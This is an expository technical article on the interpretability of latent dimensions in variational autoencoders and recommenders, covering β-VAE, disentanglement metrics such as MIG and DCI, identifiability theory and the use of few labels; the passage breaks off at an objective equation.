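# Few labels, weak supervision and the interpretability and control of latent dimensions

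## Latent dimensions, and what it means for one to be interpretable

A latent dimension is one number in the internal vector that a machine-learning model uses to represent an input, a user or an item. Any model that compresses data produces such vectors. It might reduce an image of four thousand pixels to ten numbers, or a person's viewing history to two hundred, and then work from those numbers alone. Ordinary training doesn't give any single number a meaning that people would recognise. Researchers would like each number to have one, because someone who knew that the seventh number represented how much a person likes horror films could read it, check it against what the person watches, and lower it.

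The usual architecture has two networks, an encoder that maps the input to the latent vector $z$ and a decoder that reconstructs the input from $z$. Training adjusts both until the reconstruction resembles the original. Since $z$ is far shorter than the input, it has to hold whatever best distinguishes one input from another.

A program can draw a picture of a single coloured shape, such as a small red heart near the top left of a black square, from five settings: shape, colour, size, horizontal position and vertical position. These settings are the factors of variation, the properties in which the pictures differ. Much of the research uses images of this kind because the program chooses the settings, so anyone can look up their true values for every picture.

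The true factors are harder to identify in a recommender system. In *Variational Autoencoders for Collaborative Filtering*, Liang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) represented each user of a film site by a list of 20,108 entries, one per film, with a 1 for each film the user had rated four stars or more and a 0 for the rest. The average user had about 73 ones. The encoder turned this list into 200 numbers, and the decoder turned those into a score for every film. The factors are presumably things like a taste for horror or for old comedies, but no program generated the viewing histories from a list of settings, and no file records the true values.

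### The objective, term by term

Both cases can use a variational autoencoder (VAE), in which the encoder outputs a distribution for each input instead of a point. For latent dimension $j$ it gives a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$. Training then draws $z_j = \mu_j + \sigma_j\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is random noise from a standard normal distribution, and the decoder has to reconstruct the input from that noisy draw. Training maximises

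$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

Here $q(z|x)$ is the encoder's distribution for input $x$, and $p(x|z)$ is the probability that the decoder assigns to the original input given the draw, so the left-hand term is high when reconstruction is good. The prior $p(z)$ is by convention a set of independent standard normal distributions, one per dimension. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another and equals zero only when the two coincide. For these distributions it is a plain sum over dimensions:

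$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \log \sigma_j^2\right).$$

A dimension with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every input adds nothing to the KL penalty, but it gives the decoder only noise. To make the dimension informative, the encoder must spread the means of different inputs apart or reduce the noise, and either change raises the penalty. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) therefore treats each dimension as a noisy channel and the KL term as an upper limit on the total information the dimensions carry.

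The β-VAE, which Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, introduced, changes one thing:

$$\mathcal{L}_\beta(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The β-VAE objective seeks the best reconstruction subject to a limit on the KL divergence, and β is the multiplier that enforces the limit. Setting β to 1 gives the original VAE. In the β-VAE paper, β ranged from 5 for pictures of chairs to 250 for celebrity faces. No formula gives the right value, which depends on the data and the architecture, so the researchers chose it by using a score that needs labels (recorded values of the factors) or by looking at the pictures.

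### Why a heavier penalty separates, and what it costs

The penalty bundles together several quantities. Averaged over the whole data set, it splits into three, as Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, showed:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z|x)\|p(z))\big] = I(x;z) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\prod_j q(z_j)\Big) + \sum_j D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_j)\|p(z_j)\big).$$

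The distribution $q(z)$ pools the encoder's outputs for all inputs. The mutual information $I(x;z)$ between input and latent vector measures how much knowing $z$ helps identify the input that produced it. The middle term, the total correlation, compares $q(z)$ with the distribution that would arise if every dimension varied independently, and it is zero only if they do. If two latent dimensions rise and fall together across the users of the film site, the total correlation is positive. The last term keeps each dimension, taken alone, close to its prior.

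A larger β multiplies all three. Penalising the total correlation pushes the dimensions towards independence, as intended, but penalising the mutual information removes detail from $z$ and worsens the reconstructions. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, attributed this trade-off to penalising the two together. They also pointed out that an encoder that outputs the prior for every input has a total correlation of zero, though its latent vector carries no information about the input. Low total correlation is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a meaningful separation. Kim and Mnih, like Chen and colleagues, put the extra penalty on the total correlation alone. *A Closer Look at Disentangling in β-VAE* (2019) proves that the β-VAE objective never increases as β grows, with worse reconstruction and more conditionally independent dimensions as the result.

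Factors that change few pixels are among the first to disappear under a high β, even when they matter to people. Burgess and colleagues trained a simplified model on white shapes against black, gave it the true factors as input, and gradually raised the channel's capacity from 0.5 to 25 nats (a nat is about 1.4 bits). Below 5 nats the channel carried only position, and at about 6 it began to carry size. The reconstructions showed the right shape by 15.4 nats and the right rotation by 23.8. The factors appeared in this order because drawing a shape slightly out of place gets many pixels wrong, while drawing it at the wrong angle gets few wrong. A recommender would probably lose minority tastes in the same way, since a fondness for silent films accounts for very few of the 1s in its data.

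Independence also doesn't guarantee that each dimension matches a single factor. In another experiment, Burgess and colleagues used images of a blob of light on a black canvas that differed only in the blob's horizontal and vertical position. A plain VAE used four latent dimensions for these two factors, and small steps along a dimension sometimes made the blob jump. With β at 150, the model used two dimensions and the blob moved smoothly. But the joint distribution of independent standard normals stays the same under any rotation, so two dimensions that each mixed horizontal and vertical position could be just as independent as two that did not. Burgess and colleagues suggest that the dimensions of a β-VAE tend to line up with the factors because different factors are best encoded with different amounts of noise, and the encoder can only set the noise separately for each dimension. This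 does little to align the dimensions when two factors matter about equally, as the two positions do. More generally, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that learning disentangled representations without labels is impossible unless one makes assumptions about both the models and the data.

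### Separated, nameable, controllable

People who call a latent dimension interpretable may be making any of three claims.

*Separation*, known in the literature as disentanglement, is the claim that each latent dimension responds to at most one factor. In the picture of the heart, it would mean that some dimension changes when the colour changes but not when the heart moves or grows.

*Naming* is the claim that a person can attach a word to the dimension and use the word to predict when its value will be high. For example, a person looks at the pictures with the highest values, calls the dimension "redness", and then correctly predicts whether a new picture will have a high value.

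*Control* is the claim that setting the dimension to a new value changes the output in the way the name suggests and changes nothing else. For example, raising the value of a dimension named "redness" should make the decoder produce a redder heart of the same size in the same place. In *Controllable Recommenders using Deep Generative Models and Disentanglement*, Bhargav (2021) describes such dimensions in a recommender system as "knobs". The system replaces one entry of the user's latent vector, decodes the altered vector and shows the new ranking.

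It is tempting to treat these as three stages of one achievement. They come apart rather easily.

A dimension can be cleanly separated from the others and still have no name. *Disentangled Representations in Neural Models* (2016) gives the example of a latent dimension that is the best and most independent axis for predicting a share price, but that a person would find harder to understand than separate dimensions for public opinion, the central bank and consumer confidence. Whether a dimension has a name also depends partly on the reader, so measuring the network alone cannot determine it. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) notes that a doctor may need the concept "intraepithelial" to follow an explanation, while the same word would stop a patient from understanding it. The paper concludes that separation alone cannot make a concept interpretable,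 because the model's concepts also have to match the vocabulary of a particular person.

A dimension can have an obvious name but give no control over the output. Some examples come from sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a dense internal vector, here one from inside a language model, as a longer vector in which few entries are active at a time. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes one entry that is strongly active on the word "primary" in its various spellings, so anyone inspecting it would call it the "primary" feature. Amplifying it while the model continued a sentence beginning "She saw a" did not steer the text towards the concept at low and medium settings. At a high setting, the model repeated the word "school", as if the preceding word had been "primary". Another entry gave control, but its inputs did not reveal its effect. The tokens that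 activated it most had no overlap with the words it promoted, which were all forms of "hair". Amplifying it by the right amount produced fluent text about a girl with messy hair.

Separating concepts into different features does not guarantee control over each one either, even in simple test conditions. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated sentences with known values for four concepts (grammatical voice, tense, sentiment and subject area) and fitted several kinds of sparse autoencoder to two small language models. Most features were informative about only one concept. But when the researchers adjusted the feature most correlated with a concept, several unrelated concepts often changed along with the target. The study used only four concepts and sentences from an artificial grammar, so it does not show how often this happens in ordinary use.

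A dimension can separate well without giving control, because separation depends on which changes to the input alter the dimension, while control depends on which changes in the output follow when someone alters the dimension by hand. In a VAE, the encoder and decoder train together, which loosely ties separation to control. In a language model, many layers lie between the altered vector and the text.

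Bhargav points out that when a recommender's latent space is entangled, nobody knows which dimension to adjust, and that even a user who had found the Thriller dimension might raise it and get more children's films along with the thrillers.

### Putting numbers on separation

Researchers have proposed many scores for separation. Two of them recur throughout the literature, and they reward different things.

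The mutual information gap (MIG), from Chen and colleagues, takes the factors one at a time. For factor $v_k$ it finds the latent dimension that carries the most information about it, subtracts the information carried by the runner-up, and divides by the factor's entropy $H(v_k)$, which is the total uncertainty there was to remove. Then it averages over the $K$ factors:

$$\mathrm{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{H(v_k)}\Big(I(z_{j^{(k)}};v_k) - \max_{j\neq j^{(k)}} I(z_j;v_k)\Big),$$

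where $j^{(k)}$ is the most informative dimension for factor $k$. The result lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting the runner-up penalises a rotated representation, in which two dimensions each know something about colour and something about size, and it also penalises a duplicated one, in which two dimensions both encode colour. To compute it, *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (2022) follows a common recipe: take the encoder's means for 10,000 samples, sort each dimension's values into 20 bins, and estimate the information from the counts.

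Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, start from prediction. They train one predictor per factor, with all $M$ latent dimensions as inputs, and record how heavily each predictor relies on each dimension. This gives a table $R$ in which $R_{ij}$ is the importance of dimension $i$ for factor $j$. Dividing each row by its sum gives shares $P_{ij}$; dividing each column by its sum gives shares $\tilde P_{ij}$. Then

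$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{K} P_{ij}\log_K P_{ij}, \qquad C_j = 1 + \sum_{i=1}^{M}\tilde P_{ij}\log_M \tilde P_{ij}.$$

$D_i$ is the disentanglement of dimension $i$. It is 1 if the dimension helps predict only one factor and 0 if it is equally important for predicting all of them. $C_j$ is the completeness of factor $j$. It is 1 if a single dimension captures the factor and 0 if every dimension contributes equally. The overall disentanglement score weights each $D_i$ by the dimension's share of the total importance, so a dimension that predicts nothing hardly counts. The overall completeness score is the average of $C_j$ over factors. The third score, informativeness, is the predictors' error. The framework is usually called DCI, after the initials of the three scores.

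The scores can diverge, for example, when a model has four latent dimensions, the data have two factors, and each factor is spread equally over its own two dimensions.

| Importance | Colour | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Dimension 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Dimension 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Dimension 3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Dimension 4 | 0 | 0.5 |

Each row has a single non-zero entry, so its shares are 1 and 0, its entropy is zero, and disentanglement is 1. Each column splits evenly between two of four dimensions, so its entropy to base 4 is $\log_4 2 = 0.5$ and completeness is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. If the paired dimensions are equally informative, the MIG is 0, because the two most informative dimensions for each factor are tied. The model has no single slider for colour, and the disentanglement score does not reflect this.

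If dimension 1 instead carries both factors equally and the other three are dead, disentanglement falls to 0 and completeness rises to 1. The MIG could also reach 1, because its formula takes one factor at a time and does not penalize two factors for sharing a dimension. Completeness also depends on the number of dimensions. With six more dead dimensions in the table above, the same even split would have a completeness of $1 - \log_{10} 2$, or about 0.70.

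Eastwood and Williams rendered images of a teapot that varied in two viewing angles and three colour channels, and gave each model ten dimensions. With random forests as predictors, a VAE scored 0.86 for disentanglement and 0.75 for completeness, and a β-VAE with β at 6 scored 0.90 and 0.76. Principal component analysis, a classical linear method, scored 0.50 and 0.52. With linear predictors, the same VAE scored only 0.67 and 0.62, and the β-VAE scored slightly lower. The models spread the horizontal viewing angle over several dimensions. This is hardly a fault of training, because an angle that returns to its starting point does not fit on a single line.

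All of these scores need labels. Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) point out in *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels* that nobody can therefore use the scores to train a model without supervision, and that evaluations often use as many as 10,000 labelled examples. Without labels, researchers fall back on latent traversals, in which they vary one dimension, decode at each step and look at the results. Kim and Mnih call this method subjective and too slow for comparing algorithms, but the only viable option for unlabelled data.

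Recommender researchers have to improvise labels for the true factors. Dervishaj, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025), in *Are Representation Disentanglement and Interpretability Linked in Recommendation Models?*, knew of no public recommendation data set that records them. For three of their four data sets, they grouped the 100 most popular item tags or categories into 20 clusters and assigned a user to a cluster if at least half of the user's items belonged to it. DCI scores computed this way measure agreement with those clusters, so a dimension that isolated a real taste with no corresponding tag would get no credit. Researchers have raised other doubts about the scores as well.

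### How a recommender ranks, and how researchers grade the ranking

Anyone can look at the picture a decoder produces, but grading a recommender's ranked list takes a separate measure.

In the system of Liang and colleagues, the encoder takes the user's list of ones and zeros and outputs a mean and a variance for each latent dimension. When making recommendations, the system uses the mean without added noise. The decoder gives each item a score, and the system ranks the items by score. During training, a softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one across the catalogue, so a higher probability for one item leaves less for the rest. Liang and colleagues argue that this makes the training objective better suited to ranking. It also means that changing one latent dimension can shift every item's place at once, including items unrelated to the dimension's name.

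To test the ranking, they set aside some users entirely, fed the encoder 80 per cent of each such user's history, and checked where the other 20 per cent landed in the list. The usual grade is normalised discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG. Each held-out item found at rank $r$ within the top $R$ places earns a credit that shrinks with depth:

$$\mathrm{DCG@}R = \sum_{r=1}^{R}\frac{2^{\mathrm{rel}(r)}-1}{\log_2(r+1)},$$

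where $\mathrm{rel}(r)$ is 1 if the item at rank $r$ is one of the held-out items and 0 otherwise. Dividing by the best total possible, with all the held-out items at the top, gives a number between 0 and 1. If a user has two held-out films and they appear at ranks 1 and 3, the total is $1 + 0.5 = 1.5$ against a best possible 1.63, for an NDCG of 0.92. At ranks 50 and 100 the same two films would earn 0.20. On the film data, with the list cut at 100, the VAE of Liang and colleagues averaged 0.426, against 0.386 for a standard matrix factorisation. NDCG measures only how well the list anticipates what the user chose. A model can score well with latent dimensions that nobody could name.

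The best setting of β for ranking also differed from the one that favours separation. Liang and colleagues started training with β at 0 and raised it slowly. Ranking quality peaked before β reached 1 and then fell, so they kept β below 1. The β-VAE for images needs values well above 1 for separation. Bhargav kept β at 1 or higher in a recommender to encourage separation, and removed dropout, which randomly deletes entries from the user's history during training. Bhargav reports that this model ranked as well as or better than the earlier design.

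## Why unlabelled data do not fix the meaning of a dimension

Suppose the colour and the size of the heart in the picture each follow a standard normal distribution, independently of each other. One model uses latent dimension $z_1$ for colour and $z_2$ for size, and its decoder turns the two numbers into a picture. Turning the latent space through 45 degrees gives a second model:

$$\hat z_1 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad \hat z_2 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}.$$

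Each new dimension has mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is $(1-1)/2 = 0$. Because they are jointly normal, zero covariance makes them independent, so they fit the same prior as the old pair. The second decoder rotates the vector back by 45 degrees and then does what the first decoder did. The two models therefore produce every picture with the same probability. But in the second model, making the heart one unit redder changes both dimensions by 0.71, so neither represents colour alone.

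More pictures can't show which model is right, because both models produce the same distribution of pictures. A larger sample only makes the estimate of that distribution more exact.

It would be natural to blame the normal distribution for this. Two factors spread evenly between 0 and 1 fill a square, and a turned square covers different points, so a plain rotation would give itself away. But Locatello and colleagues proved that independent factors of any shape have the same problem. Their theorem concerns a prior over two or more latent dimensions with a density $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$. For every such prior there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$, from the range of $z$ onto itself, such that $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$ and

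$$\frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and } j, \text{ almost everywhere.}$$

In words, every new dimension depends on every old one.

The proof takes a detour through the normal distribution. A function $g$ replaces each factor by its cumulative probability, which makes it uniform between 0 and 1. A function $h$ then converts each uniform number into a standard normal one. An orthogonal matrix $A$ with no zero entries mixes the results, as the 45-degree turn did, and the inverses of $h$ and $g$ restore the original distribution:

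$$f = g^{-1} \circ h^{-1} \circ A \circ h \circ g.$$

Only $A$ mixes anything, since $g$ and $h$ treat each dimension separately. There are infinitely many suitable matrices, and so infinitely many functions $f$.

With two uniform factors and the 45-degree turn, the point (0.5, 0.9) becomes (0, 1.28) on the normal scale, (−0.91, 0.91) after the turn, and (0.18, 0.82) back on the uniform scale. Raising the first factor to 0.7 while keeping the second at 0.9 gives (0.30, 0.90). Changing one factor has changed both new dimensions, yet across the whole data set they still fill the square evenly.

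The theorem allows learning without labels to succeed on a particular data set, but only if the method favours some solutions over others and the favoured solution is the true one for those data. Researchers working on the β-VAE and its relatives could still hope that their methods favoured the right solutions.

### Twelve thousand models

Locatello and colleagues tested that hope by training more than 12,000 models. They trained each of six methods, including the β-VAE and the two that penalise total correlation directly, with six penalty strengths, seven image data sets and 50 random seeds. A seed sets the random choices in a training run, such as the network's starting weights. All the models had ten latent dimensions and the same network architecture. The researchers scored them with six measures of separation, including the MIG and DCI disentanglement.

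The choice of method explained 37 per cent of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent, and the random seed accounted for the rest. Because of the seed, a run with a poor setting often scored higher than a run with a good one. No method was consistently better than the others.

Without labels, it is also hard to tell which of 50 trained models turned out well. Locatello and colleagues found no clear pattern linking the separation scores to quantities that can be computed without labels, namely reconstruction error, the KL penalty, the full training objective and the total correlation. They also tried choosing a method's settings on a labelled data set and using them on another, although this still leaves the effect of the seed to chance. When only the seed changed, and the data set and score stayed the same, the chosen setting did at least as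 well as a randomly picked model in 80.7 per cent of trials. The figure fell to 59.3 per cent with a different data set, and to 54.9 per cent, close to chance, when the score was different too.

As the penalty grew stronger, the total correlation of the noisy draws $z$ generally fell, as intended, but the total correlation of the encoder's means, which are the numbers people read and use, generally rose. Only one of the methods, which penalises correlation between the means directly, reliably avoided this.

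Even with labels, researchers have to choose a disentanglement score, and *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), the longer follow-up, reports that these scores do not always agree.

### Observing one more variable

Statisticians had already met this problem in independent component analysis (ICA), which tries to recover independent sources from mixtures of them, such as separate voices from several recordings of a crowded room. If the mixing is linear and at most one source is normally distributed, the mixtures determine the sources up to order and scale. A 1999 proof showed that they do not if the mixing can be any smooth invertible function. According to *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026), making the sources identifiable then requires extra structure. The usual approach is to observe an auxiliary variable $u$ alongside each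 example. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) lists time segments, class labels and experimental conditions as possible choices of $u$.

For example, suppose every picture of a heart carries a tag, "day" or "night". Size has variance 1 under both tags, while colour has variance 1 at night and 4 by day. The 45-degree turn still cannot be detected in the night pictures. In the day pictures, the turned dimensions have a covariance of $(4-1)/2 = 1.5$ and a correlation of 0.6. A model that requires independent dimensions under each tag therefore rules out the turned version.

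Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, built this idea into a VAE, which they called the identifiable VAE or iVAE. In place of one fixed prior it has a prior that depends on $u$:

$$p(z|u) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{Q_i(z_i)}{Z_i(u)} \exp\Big[\sum_{j=1}^{k} T_{i,j}(z_i)\,\lambda_{i,j}(u)\Big].$$

The product over the $n$ latent dimensions means that they are independent once $u$ is known. The functions $T_{i,j}$ are fixed features of $z_i$, and the weights $\lambda_{i,j}(u)$ change with $u$. $Q_i$ is a base density, and $Z_i(u)$ makes the total probability 1. For a normal distribution whose mean and variance both depend on $u$, the features are $z_i$ and $z_i^2$, so $k = 2$. The network learns the weights during training, so nobody has to specify how $u$ affects the factors.

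The guarantee requires $nk + 1$ distinct values of $u$. With ten dimensions and $k = 2$, that is 21. To see where the number comes from, suppose two different models give the same distribution of data for every $u$, and take the logarithm of both densities. Each logarithm contains some terms that depend only on the data, some that depend only on $u$, and the products $T_{i,j}(z_i)\lambda_{i,j}(u)$. Subtracting the equation for one reference value $u_0$ from the others removes the terms that depend only on the data. The other $nk$ values leave $nk$ linear equations, and solving them gives

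$$T(z) = A\,\hat T(\hat z) + c,$$

where the hats mark the second model, $A$ is an invertible matrix and $c$ a constant vector. The equations have a solution only if the values of $u$ move the weights in $nk$ independent directions. If the variance of size were always twice the variance of colour, extra tags would add nothing.

The matrix $A$ could still mix the dimensions. Mueller and colleagues call this weak identifiability, and reserve "strong" for cases where only order, scale and offset are undetermined. Khemakhem and colleagues proved that when $k$ is at least 2 and the functions are smooth enough, $A$ only reorders the dimensions, so each learned dimension is a function of one true factor. The data still do not determine which factor it is, or whether its scale is stretched or reversed.

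An exception is when the factors are normal and $u$ shifts only their means. The latent space can then still be rotated, because rotating the means with it leaves the data unchanged. For example, a class label that makes hearts redder on average, without changing how much their colour varies, doesn't fix the dimensions.

In simulations, Khemakhem and colleagues divided artificial time series into 40 segments of 1,000 points, used the segment number as $u$, and mixed five sources through a neural network. They paired each learned dimension with its most correlated source. The average correlation was above 0.95 for the iVAE, while a plain VAE, a β-VAE and a model with a total-correlation penalty all failed to recover the sources. Because the data were constructed to meet the theorem's conditions, the experiment shows that training can reach the solution the theory predicts, but not how often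 real data meet those conditions.

In a film recommender, an item attribute could serve as $u$. A single yes-or-no attribute such as "horror" has too few values for more than one dimension, but ten such attributes have up to 1,024 combinations. The other conditions are harder to meet. Among films with the same attributes, the remaining factors would have to vary independently, and the attributes would have to affect more than those factors' averages. The proof also covers only continuous observations, whereas viewing histories made of ones and zeros are discrete. Khemakhem and colleagues claimed the result for discrete data too in the published paper, but withdrew that claim after finding an error, although their simulations still suggest that it holds.

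The number of values the extra variable must take grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, which is demanding if each value requires a new experiment. Under linear mixing, Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, recover the factors from a number of unknown interventions that grows only with the logarithm of the number of dimensions. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) shows that pairs of related examples can replace the extra variable.

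### Fixed but nameless

Even if all the conditions hold and the seventh dimension is a function of exactly one true factor, the theorem does not establish whether that factor is "horror". The extra variable records only which group an example belongs to, not how much of any factor it has.

Principal components are well defined but often have no clear interpretation, as *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) observes. The paper distinguishes whether anyone can interpret a factor at all from whether the factor corresponds to a concept that people find meaningful. Identifiability helps with the first question, but proof cannot settle the second, because such concepts have no formal definition. Even "size" can mean physical size, file size or the size of a population. A factor's meaning to people has to come from concept labels or metadata.

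*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) goes further and questions the phrase "true factors". It treats the ground-truth variables in these theorems as reference points for stating which distinctions could be recovered from the available data and assumptions, not as objects that exist in the observations. An identifiability theorem then picks out a class of equivalent descriptions, and people may or may not use any of them.

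Matching dimensions to words is a separate step that requires labels. In *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025) matched an iVAE's dimensions to known factors on a synthetic data set. Their linear method got 56 per cent of the matches wrong with ten labelled examples and 2 per cent wrong with 1,000.

### Structure in place of labels

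Locatello and colleagues left open the possibility that further assumptions could fix the meaning of a dimension, and much of the later theory looks for assumptions that need no labels or extra variable. One option is to change the prior. The 2025 survey just mentioned describes a result for priors made of several distinct normal clusters, because a rotation would change how the clusters are arranged. *On the Identifiability of Quantized Factors* (2023) instead pursues a weaker goal, and proves that unlabelled data can identify a coarse, stepped version of each factor. Most recent work, though, restricts how the factors produce the observations.

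A recommender can illustrate the assumption of *sparse dependence*. Suppose a taste for horror affects a user's ratings of three horror films, and a taste for comedy affects the ratings of three comedies. There are then six links between tastes and films. Rotating the two dimensions by 45 degrees makes each one affect all six films, which gives twelve links. A method that penalises links will therefore select the original pair.

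The links are the non-zero entries of the decoder's Jacobian, the table of derivatives of each output with respect to each latent dimension. In *Diverse Dictionary Learning*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) add a penalty on these entries to the training objective and study what this guarantees when the links overlap. Suppose films A and B both depend on the tastes for horror and comedy, and film C depends on those two tastes and on patience with subtitles. The method can separate patience with subtitles from the two tastes because only film C depends on it. The tastes for horror and comedy may stay mixed because every film here depends on both.

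Recovering every dimension requires a pattern of links that singles out each one. For each dimension, earlier work required a group of observations that have only that dimension in common. Zheng and colleagues also allow it to be the only dimension that one observation in a group depends on and the others do not, or the only one that all the others depend on and that observation does not. Together, the observations in such a group must depend on all the dimensions. The true pattern can be quite dense as long as it varies enough, and the factors need not be independent. The proof does assume that the decoder loses no information and is sufficiently nonlinear, and that the learned Jacobian has no more links than the true one.

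The measured gains are modest. Zheng and colleagues added the penalty to Kim and Mnih's method and compared DCI disentanglement on three image data sets.

| Data set | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 0.484 | 0.575 |
| Cars3D | 0.135 | 0.144 |
| MPI3D | 0.345 | 0.384 |

On a stronger diffusion-based method, the penalty raised the score on Shapes3D from 0.901 to 0.947 and lowered it on MPI3D from 0.676 to 0.667. Each score is an average over three seeds, which is few given how much Locatello and colleagues found results to depend on the seed. Most of these differences are smaller than the spread between runs. Penalising the latent values themselves, so that few are active at a time, usually helped less and often made the scores worse.

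*DSReg* (2026) uses no decoder. It proves identifiability up to order and sign from a similar condition on the pattern of links and the assumption that separate influences do not cancel out.

*Geometric* assumptions concern the directions in which factors move the output. Under local isometry, a small step in the latent space produces a step of the same length in the data. Conformal maps relax this by preserving only angles. *Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (2025) lists both among the restrictions that researchers have used, along with additive and piecewise linear forms. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, need only that different factors move the output in perpendicular directions:

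$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_i}^{\!\top} \frac{\partial f}{\partial z_j} = 0 \quad \text{for } i \neq j,$$

where $f$ now stands for the function that turns factors into observations. If the factors are independent and at most one is normal, this condition and some technical ones identify them. The two normal factors at the start of this section remain unidentified.

Perpendicular directions are not enough to identify dependent factors. Simon and colleagues give the example of a ball on a field, whose position could be described by x and y coordinates or by a distance and an angle. Both descriptions satisfy the perpendicularity condition, so they choose between them by also requiring that every combination of factor values can occur. Altitude and temperature meet this requirement although they are correlated, because someone can heat a room on a mountain.

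Simon and colleagues' result is better read as an exception that the impossibility theorem for unsupervised disentanglement already allows, since the theorem concerns data and models without such restrictions. They present it instead as a challenge to the claim that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible. It is also unsettled how much the perpendicular condition contributes by itself. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* notes that a 2021 condition of this sort excludes the classic counterexamples but is not known to give full identifiability alone. Simon and colleagues also require that varying several factors together reveals no interaction that varying them one at a time would miss.

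The experiments used 720 invertible networks trained on synthetic data with three, six or nine factors. Networks trained without the constraint fitted the data well but consistently failed to recover the factors. Those trained with it often recovered them almost perfectly, and did about as well with dependent factors as with independent ones. These data were also designed to satisfy the assumptions.

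Their experiment on the β-VAE may be more informative, because it helps explain a method people already use. Earlier theoretical work had shown that the encoder's separate noise for each dimension pushes the decoder towards perpendicular directions. Simon and colleagues replaced that noise with a more flexible kind and left the pressure towards independence unchanged. DCI disentanglement fell from 0.53 to 0.18 on one image data set and from 0.19 to 0.10 on another. The partial success of the β-VAE therefore seems to depend a good deal on the shape of its noise, much as Burgess and colleagues had suggested. Its results also vary widely between runs, and the score of 0.53 had a standard deviation of 0.30 across ten seeds.

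Tastes probably fit the perpendicular condition worse than shapes do. Liking horror and liking thrillers raise the scores of many of the same films, so the two directions overlap. Sparse dependence allows some overlap but requires films that distinguish the two tastes. Zheng and colleagues concede that researchers can rarely verify such assumptions in practice. Checking whether a learned dimension follows a particular taste requires at least a few users or films labelled for that taste.

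## A few labelled examples: selecting, training and matching

Someone with half a million unlabelled pictures of shapes could record the shape, colour, size and position in a hundred of them by hand. There are three ways to use those labels. *Selection* means training many models without labels, scoring each one on the labelled pictures with a measure of separation such as the MIG, and keeping the best. *Training* with labels means adding a term to the objective that ties chosen latent dimensions to the labelled factors. *Matching* means using the labels to find which dimension of a trained model goes with which factor. This only names the dimensions, so it can't fix a model that has mixed two factors together.

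In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 52,000 models to compare two uses of a few labels: selecting among trained models and guiding the training itself. Several later methods build directly on theirs.

### Choosing among models trained without labels

Some of the 12,000 models in the earlier comparison were good, but researchers could not identify them without labels. A few labels would solve this if the separation scores still worked on a very small sample. That was doubtful, because the scores are noisy even on large samples.

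Locatello and colleagues used four data sets with complete records of the factors: dSprites (white shapes on black), Shapes3D (coloured solids in a room), Cars3D (rendered cars) and SmallNORB (toys photographed under controlled conditions). They labelled either 100 or 1,000 examples; 100 was 0.01 per cent of dSprites and 0.5 per cent of Cars3D. They used four kinds of label. Perfect labels gave the exact value of every factor, and binned labels sorted each factor into at most five values. In noisy labels, each value had a 10 per cent chance of being random. Partial labels covered only two factors, drawn at random.

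For every set of labels, they trained 36 models with each of four unsupervised methods, using six penalty strengths and six seeds. They kept the model that scored best on the labelled examples and then tested it on 10,000 other examples with exact labels.

The MIG and DCI disentanglement, computed on only 100 examples, ranked the models much as most of the final test scores did. The SAP score was less reliable. It relies on a classifier trained to predict each factor from each dimension, and 100 examples are too few when a factor has many values, such as the 183 types of car in Cars3D. The SAP score became considerably more reliable with 1,000 labels, and also when binning reduced every factor to five values. Binning generally did not seem to harm selection, and noise made little difference. With only two factors labelled, the correlation with the final test scores was lower but still high.

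Selection saves labelling but requires more computing, since it discards 35 of every 36 models. The whole study took about eight and a half years of GPU time.

### Putting the labels into the objective

Training with labels assigns each labelled factor its own dimension from the start. With both extra terms written as penalties, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}(x)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[R_u(x)\big] - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[R_s(x,y)\big].$$

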